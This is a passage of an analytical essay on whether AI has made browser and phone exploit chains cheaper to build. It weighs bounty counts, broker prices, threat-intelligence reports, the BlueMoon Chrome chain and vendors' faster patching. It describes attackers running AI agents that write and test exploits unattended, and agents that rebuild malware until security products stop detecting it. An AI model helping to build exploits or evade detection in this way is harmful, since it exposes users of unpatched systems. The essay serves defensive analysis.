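The limit of four also makes future counts harder to interpret. As of mid-October, Google had not said when it would offer more full-chain bonuses. XBOW spent about $40,000 on models for its August chain, so selling a similar chain to Google in parts for $33,000 would lose money even before staff costs. A team with a new chain now has a reason to wait or sell it elsewhere, so if Google receives no full chains over the winter, that won't mean nobody can build them.

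Google's total payments are less informative. Google paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024 and $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to OKDIARIO. The average payment per researcher rose 28 percent, which could reflect higher productivity or the bonuses Google introduced in 2025.

### Brokers and spyware companies

A broker could answer much of the question from its own records. It knows how many chains it was offered each year, which suppliers are new, and how long a supplier takes to replace a chain after a vendor breaks it. But it has good reasons to keep this secret, because customers would ask for a discount if it announced that AI had made chains easy to build, and suppliers would ask for more money if it told them chains were as hard to find as ever.

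Spyware companies, by contrast, sell continued access to phones and computers, so they want governments to believe that they will always have another working chain. Claiming to use AI could help them persuade governments of this, whether or not AI had built anything.

Outsiders often learn about these companies from attacks on their customers' targets. Security Point Break's *Chrome Zero-Day Used to Drop Memento Labs’ Spyware* (2025) describes research by the security company Kaspersky that links a Chrome sandbox escape to spyware from Memento Labs. The article appeared on 28 October 2025, seven months after Google fixed the flaw on 25 March. With a similar delay, outsiders would not connect a chain that Google fixed in September 2026 to its supplier until April 2027, and even then they might not learn how the supplier had built it.

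AI companies can sometimes see more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude by groups that include commercial spyware vendors. This shows interest from the industry, but not that Claude wrote exploits for it, since spyware companies also need a lot of ordinary software, such as the control panel their customers use.

#### What prices can show

Brokers' published prices look like a convenient measure of supply. If AI makes chains cheaper to build, competition should push the price down. But several other things move prices too:

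| What changes | Price of a chain | Chains sold |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes chains cheaper to build | Falls | Rise |
| Governments want more chains | Rises | Rise |
| Vendors make their products harder to attack | Rises | Fall |
| Sellers lose customers, for example through sanctions | Falls | Fall |

Price alone can't distinguish the first row from the last. Even with both figures, the causes can cancel out. Suppose a chain takes 30 person-months at $20,000 each and half of all attempts succeed. The seller's break-even price is then $1.2 million per finished chain. With AI, an attempt takes 10 person-months plus $100,000 of computing, and three-quarters succeed, so the break-even price falls to $400,000. If vendors then make the work twice as hard, the price rises to $800,000. If they make it four times as hard, the price reaches $1.6 million, which is more than before AI, although each chain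 would cost much more without AI.

Published prices are also weak evidence because they are offers rather than sales. A broker can advertise an enormous sum for a chain that nobody can deliver and never have to pay it. A lower offer might mean that chains are plentiful, or just that the broker already has the one its customers want.

Google's full-chain reward is easier to interpret because the price is fixed and the count is public. If Google bought more chains each year at $250,000, government demand couldn't explain the increase. Either chains would have become easier to build or other buyers would have become less attractive. However, Google stopped the count at four.

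### What attackers have done with AI

#### A criminal zero-day

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with help from AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. The exploit let anyone with a valid user's login details bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool.

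Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The script had tutorial-like explanations, a textbook-like layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

This flaw has little to do with full exploit chains, because the attacker did not need to control memory or escape a sandbox. It was a logic error in the tool, where a developer had wrongly trusted something. Google Threat Intelligence Group says models are good at spotting such errors because they can infer what the code is supposed to do.

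The case helps explain which AI-assisted exploits become public. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Help Net Security that criminals have to keep changing targets to extort money, so they find it hard to use a zero-day for long and do best to use it quickly (*Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*). Analysts have far more chances to catch an exploit used in a rushed attack on many victims than a chain that a government uses on a dozen phones.

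#### Experienced state groups

The same report also describes cases closer to AI helping professional exploit developers. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this gives APT45 a stock of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI. Other groups tried out AI agents in deliberately vulnerable test environments, which Google takes as a sign that they wanted to make their exploits more reliable.

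Here an existing team gets more work done, as the claim predicts, but there is no sign that the work produced a browser or phone exploit chain. Google also does not say how many exploits the group could have managed without AI. Google sells threat intelligence and AI tools for defenders, so it benefits when customers take AI-assisted attacks seriously.

Faster attacks aren't necessarily due to AI either. Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr told The Hacker News that AI was already speeding up the discovery and use of flaws, but that timelines had been shrinking for years. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2020 would need to account for that earlier trend.

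#### Anthropic's exploit foundries

Anthropic examined attacks that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and judged the uplift from AI by how much faster attackers worked, how many targets they could handle, and how far into those targets they got. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic had no comparable group of attackers working without AI, so its assessment of uplift relies on investigators' estimates of what the same people would have managed without it.

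The case most relevant to exploit development involves Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, whose system Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. The operators set up AI agents to examine the software of network appliances and security products, identify possible flaws, write exploits and test them on lab copies. The agents kept working while the operators were away. One agent workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group had working exploits for several families of appliances.

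Two of the operators were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. They weren't complete novices, and they had built tools and a collection of notes on flaws for the agents to use, but they were not the experienced exploit developers who, according to the claim, would benefit first. The agents' work resembles the prepared runs described earlier, and people near the start of their careers did the preparation.

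That counts against the claim, because if students can run a zero-day operation against security products, professionals' lead may be short. However, the group targeted appliances and security software rather than browsers or phones with several sandboxes to get through. Anthropic also found that the attacks it studied used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Its conclusion that AI has closed much of the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers is based mainly on such attacks.

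In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group had a full iPhone exploit chain called DarkSword among its tools, and used AI to manage and rework the toolkit. Anthropic does not say that AI built DarkSword. It gives most detail about the group's malware, which AI agents tested against security products and, if it was recognised, rebuilt until it no longer was. This keeps an attack going after the exploit chain has succeeded, but disguising a program is much easier than finding a new flaw to replace one that Apple has fixed.

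Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which it attributes partly to their safeguards. Its investigators can't see what people do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own machines, and some attackers used API keys stolen from legitimate customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. A disciplined exploit team that wanted to keep the flaws it had found secret would probably avoid Claude. Like Google, Anthropic has an interest in what it reports, since the report advertises both what its models can do and how well it polices them.

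### BlueMoon

BlueMoon is the strongest public candidate for a full exploit chain that attackers built with AI and used on victims. *Once in a BlueMoon*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes four espionage groups that used the same set of exploits against Chrome and Windows. CyberInsider reports that another security company, Volexity, documented the attacks independently.

BlueMoon exploits a flaw in Chrome's script engine, escapes the engine's inner sandbox, and then uses a flaw in the Windows kernel to get out of the renderer and run a program of the attacker's choice. The victim only has to open a link. BlueMoon is therefore a full chain by the definition used here, although it works only on older versions of Windows.

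Chrome's developers had already fixed both browser flaws in the public source code, but the fixes had not reached ordinary users. Here is the timeline for the script engine flaw:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The fix appears in Chromium's public code |
| 28 August | A China-aligned group called TA412 starts using BlueMoon |
| 2 September | A second China-aligned group uses it against American aerospace companies |
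| 3 September | Chrome users begin to receive the fix |

Proofpoint thinks the BlueMoon developer probably worked from the public fixes. If so, the developer had at most 21 days between the fix for the script engine and the first attack. That doesn't prove that AI helped, since the median exploit in RAND's old records took 22 days to develop. But the BlueMoon developer had to exploit a modern browser engine, escape its inner sandbox and connect both steps to the Windows exploit.

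Even a small saving of time from AI could still have mattered a great deal. If the developer had needed another week, TA412 would have started after Chrome's fix came out, and the chain would have worked only on browsers that had not been updated.

#### Did AI help to build it?

Proofpoint found several signs of AI assistance but considers none of them conclusive. Comments in the code record successive rounds of debugging, explain why earlier attempts failed and list what future changes must not break. One comment refers to a handover document of the kind AI agents often use to pass work between sessions. The code also includes a request for whoever is testing it to send back the full log.

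A human team whose testers worked elsewhere might write similar notes. The handover document is harder to explain that way, but people write those too. There are also references to a Google contest for exploiting V8. The developer may have been preparing an entry, or may have used the contest as a cover story to persuade a model to help.

The Windows exploit looks older than the rest. Its timestamp is from 2025 and doesn't appear to be forged, and Proofpoint suspects that the developer reused an exploit already on hand. If so, any help from AI in August would have gone mostly into the browser stages. An established team could benefit from its stock of exploits in this way, using one it already has for the last stage and quickly building the missing stages with AI. But a newcomer who had bought the Windows exploit could have done the same.

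The attackers also took less care to avoid detection than is usual with browser chains. By default, BlueMoon downloads a program in a way that gives security software several chances to detect it. Proofpoint sees this as a sign that the attackers were in a hurry, and suggests that such chains may be getting cheaper. Attackers do have less reason to protect a chain they can easily replace. But these attackers knew that a fix was coming, so they had little reason to protect this one even if it was expensive.

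Proofpoint is almost certain that the groups' versions all came from one source, but doesn't know how the groups got them. Nobody has publicly identified the developer. AI help seems plausible, perhaps likely, but the evidence doesn't show whether the chain depended on it or whether an experienced exploit developer was in charge.

### Why professionals leave few traces

Somebody had removed the comments and diagnostic messages from some versions of BlueMoon. If analysts had caught only those versions, they would have missed most of the evidence of AI use. Removing comments takes almost no effort, and a professional team has good reason to do it before delivering an exploit chain.

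Much of what AI contributes would not be visible in the finished code. Gemini helped Calif choose promising flaws, and Claude supplied a theorem that recovered distorted data. Someone who captured Calif's exploit would see the flaws and the resulting calculation, but could not tell where either came from. Models also save time by ruling out ideas that don't work, and the finished exploit doesn't include those ideas.

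Analysts are therefore most likely to notice AI in the work of people who are careless or in a hurry. If few AI-assisted chains contain recognisable traces, finding none is weak evidence that professionals don't use AI. Suppose it is equally likely that professional teams use AI for 80 percent of their chains or for none, and that only one in ten AI-assisted chains contains traces. If analysts capture five chains and find no traces, the probability that the teams use AI falls only from 50 to 40 percent. If eight in ten AI-assisted chains had traces, the same result would reduce it to less than 1 percent.

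Traces can also make AI's role look larger than it was. A developer might write an exploit by hand and then ask a model to add comments or tidy up the code. The comments would look like a model's work, but the chain would not be attributable to AI because it would have existed without it. To show that AI mattered, investigators would need evidence of how the exploit was developed, such as model logs or testimony from the developers.

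### Signs that would count

Because single exploits reveal so little, patterns over many chains are more useful. Some would be visible from outside:

| Sign | Who could see it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More full chains a year | Vendors and threat analysts | New rewards, better detection |
| Faster replacement of chains that vendors break | Analysts who follow one supplier | A stock of spare exploits |
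| Less time between a public fix and an attack | Vendors and analysts | Attackers who already knew about the flaw |
| Suppliers attacking products outside their speciality | Brokers and analysts | New staff, or exploits bought from others |
| Chains used on less valuable targets | Analysts | A fix that is about to make the chain useless |
| More spending on computing for each developer | Employers and investigators | Computing used for other work |

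Most of these signs could come from either professionals using AI or models working alone. To tell which, investigators would need to know who supplied the chains. If suppliers who were already building chains in 2024 produced more of them with about the same number of staff, that would support the claim. Many new suppliers with no exploit developers would count against it.

The number of chains per year is the most direct sign, but outsiders see so few that even a large change is easy to miss. Suppose analysts normally catch an average of four chains a year, and AI doubles that to eight. Because the count varies by chance, they would need to catch at least nine in a year to rule out an ordinary year with about 95 percent confidence. Even at the doubled rate, they would catch that many in only about 41 percent of years. They would also have to be sure that the increase didn't come from getting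 better at catching chains.

Replacement times may be more revealing, because analysts can compare a supplier with its own past. The vendor's fix gives the starting date, and the next attack with a new chain from the same supplier gives the latest date by which the replacement was ready. If a supplier that used to need nine months returns within weeks once or twice, it may have had spare chains in stock. If it replaced four chains in a row that quickly without hiring more developers, it would either have had a very large stockpile or have found a much faster way to build chains.

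## Whether faster bug-fixing offsets faster exploit development

The models that help people write exploits also help vendors find and fix the flaws those exploits need. A supplier might therefore produce more chains than it used to, and replace broken ones within weeks, but still have fewer working chains if vendors break them even faster.

### Production, lifetime and stock

When production and losses are steady, **the number of working exploit chains equals the rate at which teams produce them multiplied by the average time each lasts.** Suppose teams worldwide produce one chain a month and each lasts 12 months on average. They then hold 12 working chains. If AI doubles production to two a month but cuts the average lifetime to four months, they hold eight. At the doubled rate, chains would have to last six months on average for teams to still hold 12.

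The stock takes time to settle, so it matters which change comes first. If production doubled six months before lifetimes fell, the stock would climb to nearly 17 chains and then take about three months to drop back below 12. (This assumes that old chains are no likelier to break than new ones.)

The stock of working chains matters most to a government that wants to be able to get into a phone at any time. Criminals who attack thousands of people in a chain's first week lose very little if it stops working in its fourth month instead of its twelfth. The increase from 12 to 24 new chains a year would matter more to them and to their victims.

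### How many flaws vendors are fixing

In July, Google reported that it had fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. Google itself found 371 of the 429 flaws fixed in Chrome 149, according to a report on longform.social. One sandbox escape that Google found with its Gemini model this year had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

Firefox security fixes rose just as sharply. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 flaws in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. Outsiders reported only 41 of the 423.

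Chrome's fixes since August show no clear sign that the flaws are running out. Most figures below come from Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) and later posts in that series. The other two come from ETV Bharat's *Chrome 155 Update Fixes 247 Security Flaws, Including 4 Critical Bugs* (2026) and PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026).

| Release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Source |
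|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 152 | 25 August | 327 | Google |
| Chrome 153 | 8 September | 230 | Google |
| Chrome 154 | 22 September | 108 | Google |
| Chrome 155 | Early October | 247 | ETV Bharat |
| Chrome 156 | 20 October | 353 | Google |
| Chrome 158 | 17 November | 204 | Google |
| Update to Chrome 158 | 1 December | 229 | PCQuest |

Google moved from a four-week to a two-week release schedule with Chrome 153, so the later releases pack their fixes into half the time.

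These counts don't show how many exploits the fixes broke. Mozilla generally doesn't check whether a flaw is usable in a real attack, and most flaws would never have become part of an exploit chain. A steady count also doesn't show that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible, because newer models find flaws that older ones missed and developers keep adding code.

Chrome ships about 1,700 components from outside projects, and many of those projects can't fix flaws as fast as Google does. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of a year's new code. OpenAI argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them.

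So far, faster bug-fixing hasn't reduced the number of Chrome zero-days that attackers are known to have used. Google patched the eighth of 2026 on 9 November, matching the total for all of 2025, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). The count could be level because faster exploit development and faster fixing cancelled out, or because neither has affected the exploit trade much yet. It is also small enough that an underlying average of anywhere from about four to 15 could plausibly produce it.

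### Two ways to lose a flaw

A team loses a flaw when the vendor fixes it, whether the vendor found it or another researcher reported it. AI makes both cases more likely, but the team's losses depend on whether other people find the same flaws.

Suppose a browser has 1,000 exploitable flaws and the vendor fixes 300 of them in a year. If those 300 are random, an exploit team loses about 30 percent of its stored flaws. But if the team found its flaws by running the same model as the vendor with similar instructions, it could lose most of them. Experts who can find flaws that models miss should therefore keep those flaws longer.

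A possible example comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in May where researchers attacked up-to-date products on stage. Orange Tsai, of the security company DEVCORE, escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser by combining four logic errors. According to Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, none of the errors was catastrophic alone. A vendor's scan could easily give each of them a low priority. However, models are becoming good at finding logic errors, so attackers may not keep this advantage.

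#### The Firefox entries at Pwn2Own

A single patch can ruin several teams' work at once, as happened at the same contest. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw during safety tests and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest, which prompted five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. Nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists two of the withdrawals on the first day and a Firefox attempt on the second day that failed to work in the time allowed.

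OpenAI's model may deserve only part of the credit. Mozilla (2026) fixed five flaws in that update, and a researcher called ggwhyp had reported four of them, three in the script engine and one a sandbox escape. The three entries that Childs names attacked only the renderer, so fixing a flaw reported by either OpenAI or ggwhyp could have broken a contestant's exploit. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that, at the same time, some researchers turned away from the full contest published their exploits, including some for Firefox.

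Only two researchers signed up to attack Firefox at Pwn2Own in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025). In 2026, there were three times as many entries and none succeeded, as we would expect if the objection is right. But fragile exploits are unusually likely to fail in a contest, because entrants have to wait for a fixed date, while an attacker can strike as soon as the exploit works.

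#### A reported flaw still works for a while

A flaw remains usable until the vendor ships the fix. On the contest's last day, one entrant exploited Red Hat Linux with two flaws, one of which was already known. Childs lists this as a partial success that still earned $7,000.

Chrome's release notes show how long fixes can take. Researchers reported the six critical flaws fixed in Chrome 156 between 5 and 17 days before its release. For the six fixed in Chrome 158, the gap was between 22 and 63 days, and one critical flaw reported in March was not fixed until Chrome 152 in August. At least once this year, attackers used a V8 flaw that a researcher had reported about six weeks before the patch, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026).

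Vendors can also make flaws useless without finding them. Mozilla changed Firefox to block one type of sandbox escape entirely, and later saw models try that route many times and fail. Google is adding a protection that it hopes will neutralise up to 90 percent of one common type of memory flaw in the main part of the GPU process, where Calif's chain ended. A change like that could make many of a team's stored flaws useless at once, along with the primitives built from them.

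### Replacing a broken link

Losing one flaw breaks a chain, but the other links still work. If a chain has three links that each last three years on average, the chain lasts one year. If the links last only one year, the chain lasts four months, as in the example above. (This assumes that the losses are independent and equally likely at any age.)

When the chain breaks, the team needs one new link rather than three. Suppose it takes two months to replace a link and six months to build a whole chain. The share of time in which the team has a working chain is the chain's average life divided by that life plus the repair time:

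| Average life of the chain | Time to restore it | Share of time with a working chain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months, one link | 86% |
| 4 months | 6 months, starting again | 40% |
| 4 months | 2 months, one link | 67% |
| 4 months | 20 days, one link with AI | 86% |
| 4 months | 1 week, from a spare | 95% |

If faster bug-fixing makes exploit chains last a third as long, developers using AI have to repair them three times as fast for the customer to notice no difference. That seems achievable. XBOW built a whole chain in six days. Trend Micro reports that most Pwn2Own contestants used AI agents to find flaws or develop exploits, though nobody measured how much time this saved.

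An established team with spare links has an advantage, but vendors' fixes can disable the spares too. A team with ten stored sandbox escapes would lose one about every four months if each lasted three years, and almost one a month if each lasted a year. It would have to keep finding new ones to maintain its stock.

Flaws in new code may not last long enough to be useful to exploit developers. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable V8 flaws, and Google fixed three of them within days of their entering the code. Google also checks code changes with AI every day, and in May alone it stopped more than 20 flaws before they reached users. Trend Micro notes that a contestant can also lose weeks of work to an ordinary update.

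### From the public fix to the update

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its fix is published, until people install the update. Google calls this period the patch gap. Attackers used to need much of that time to write the exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic's models have since taken only hours to exploit some flaws that Firefox and Windows patches had fixed.

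If an exploit used to take 30 days and now takes one, the time left for attacks changes as follows:

| Delay before the target updates | Left after 30 days of work | Left after 1 day of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 6 days |
| 19 days | None | 18 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 89 days |

The median delay between public fix and release was 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. For software that updates this quickly, faster exploit development gives attackers an opportunity they barely had before to use that delay. BlueMoon's makers exploited this kind of delay in Chrome.

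Targets that are slow to update were already exposed, but they now have many more known flaws. The five major Chrome releases in the table from 153 onwards average 228 fixes per fortnight, so a copy of Chrome that is 12 weeks out of date lacks nearly 1,400 fixes. Before Chrome 149, the same delay meant missing about 140. Most of these flaws are no use in an exploit chain, but an attacker has roughly ten times as many to choose from as before. Vendors' fixes therefore reduce the number of exploits that work on updated machines but increase the number that work on outdated ones.

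Browser makers are trying to shorten the delay. Mozilla has moved its smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Google ships security updates every week and is testing two a week. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, but this must describe its faster cases, because its release notes show longer waits. Users then have to restart the browser to apply the update. Chrome now restarts itself on a Mac when no windows are open, and Google is developing a way to update most of the browser while it runs.

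Many businesses delay new features without necessarily delaying security fixes. Google's Extended Stable version of Chrome gets features every eight weeks and security fixes every week, according to Android Authority's *Google puts Chrome updates on the fast track with its newest release* (2026). Windows patching is slower. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

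### Which way the balance tips

| Target | Usual delay for fixes | Likely effect on the usable stock | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox on desktops that restart often | Days to weeks | Smaller if AI speeds up exploit work only modestly | Low |
| iPhones | Days to weeks | Unclear | Very low |
| Android phones | Days for the browser, often months for the kernel | Probably larger | Low |
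| Apps with their own copy of a browser | Weeks to months | Larger | Fairly high |
| Industrial and medical devices | Months or longer | Larger, though many attacks on them need no full chain | Fairly high |

The effect of faster bug-fixing is hard to judge on Android phones because the exploits in a chain last for different lengths of time. Chrome updates through Google's app store, but a kernel fix usually has to go through the phone's manufacturer. The browser exploit will probably stop working first, while the kernel exploit keeps working on many phones. A mobile team with a good kernel exploit can then use AI to build one browser exploit after another, much as BlueMoon's developer seems to have done on Windows.

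OpenAI says researchers found more than ten exploitable flaws in Safari in about a week, so Apple may be able to remove many flaws quickly. But an iPhone exploit chain also needs flaws in closed system software, and there are no comparable figures for how fast Apple is finding those.

For desktop browsers, whether faster bug-fixing offsets faster exploit development depends mostly on how much faster professional teams have become. If AI only doubles their output, vendors can keep the number of working exploit chains from growing by cutting the average chain's life from 12 months to six. If output has risen sixfold, vendors would have to cut it to two months. Sixfold is the low end of the range for XBOW if its first chain is counted. One of the six critical flaws in Chrome 158 was fixed about two months after it was reported, and nobody knows how long attackers might have had it before the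 report.
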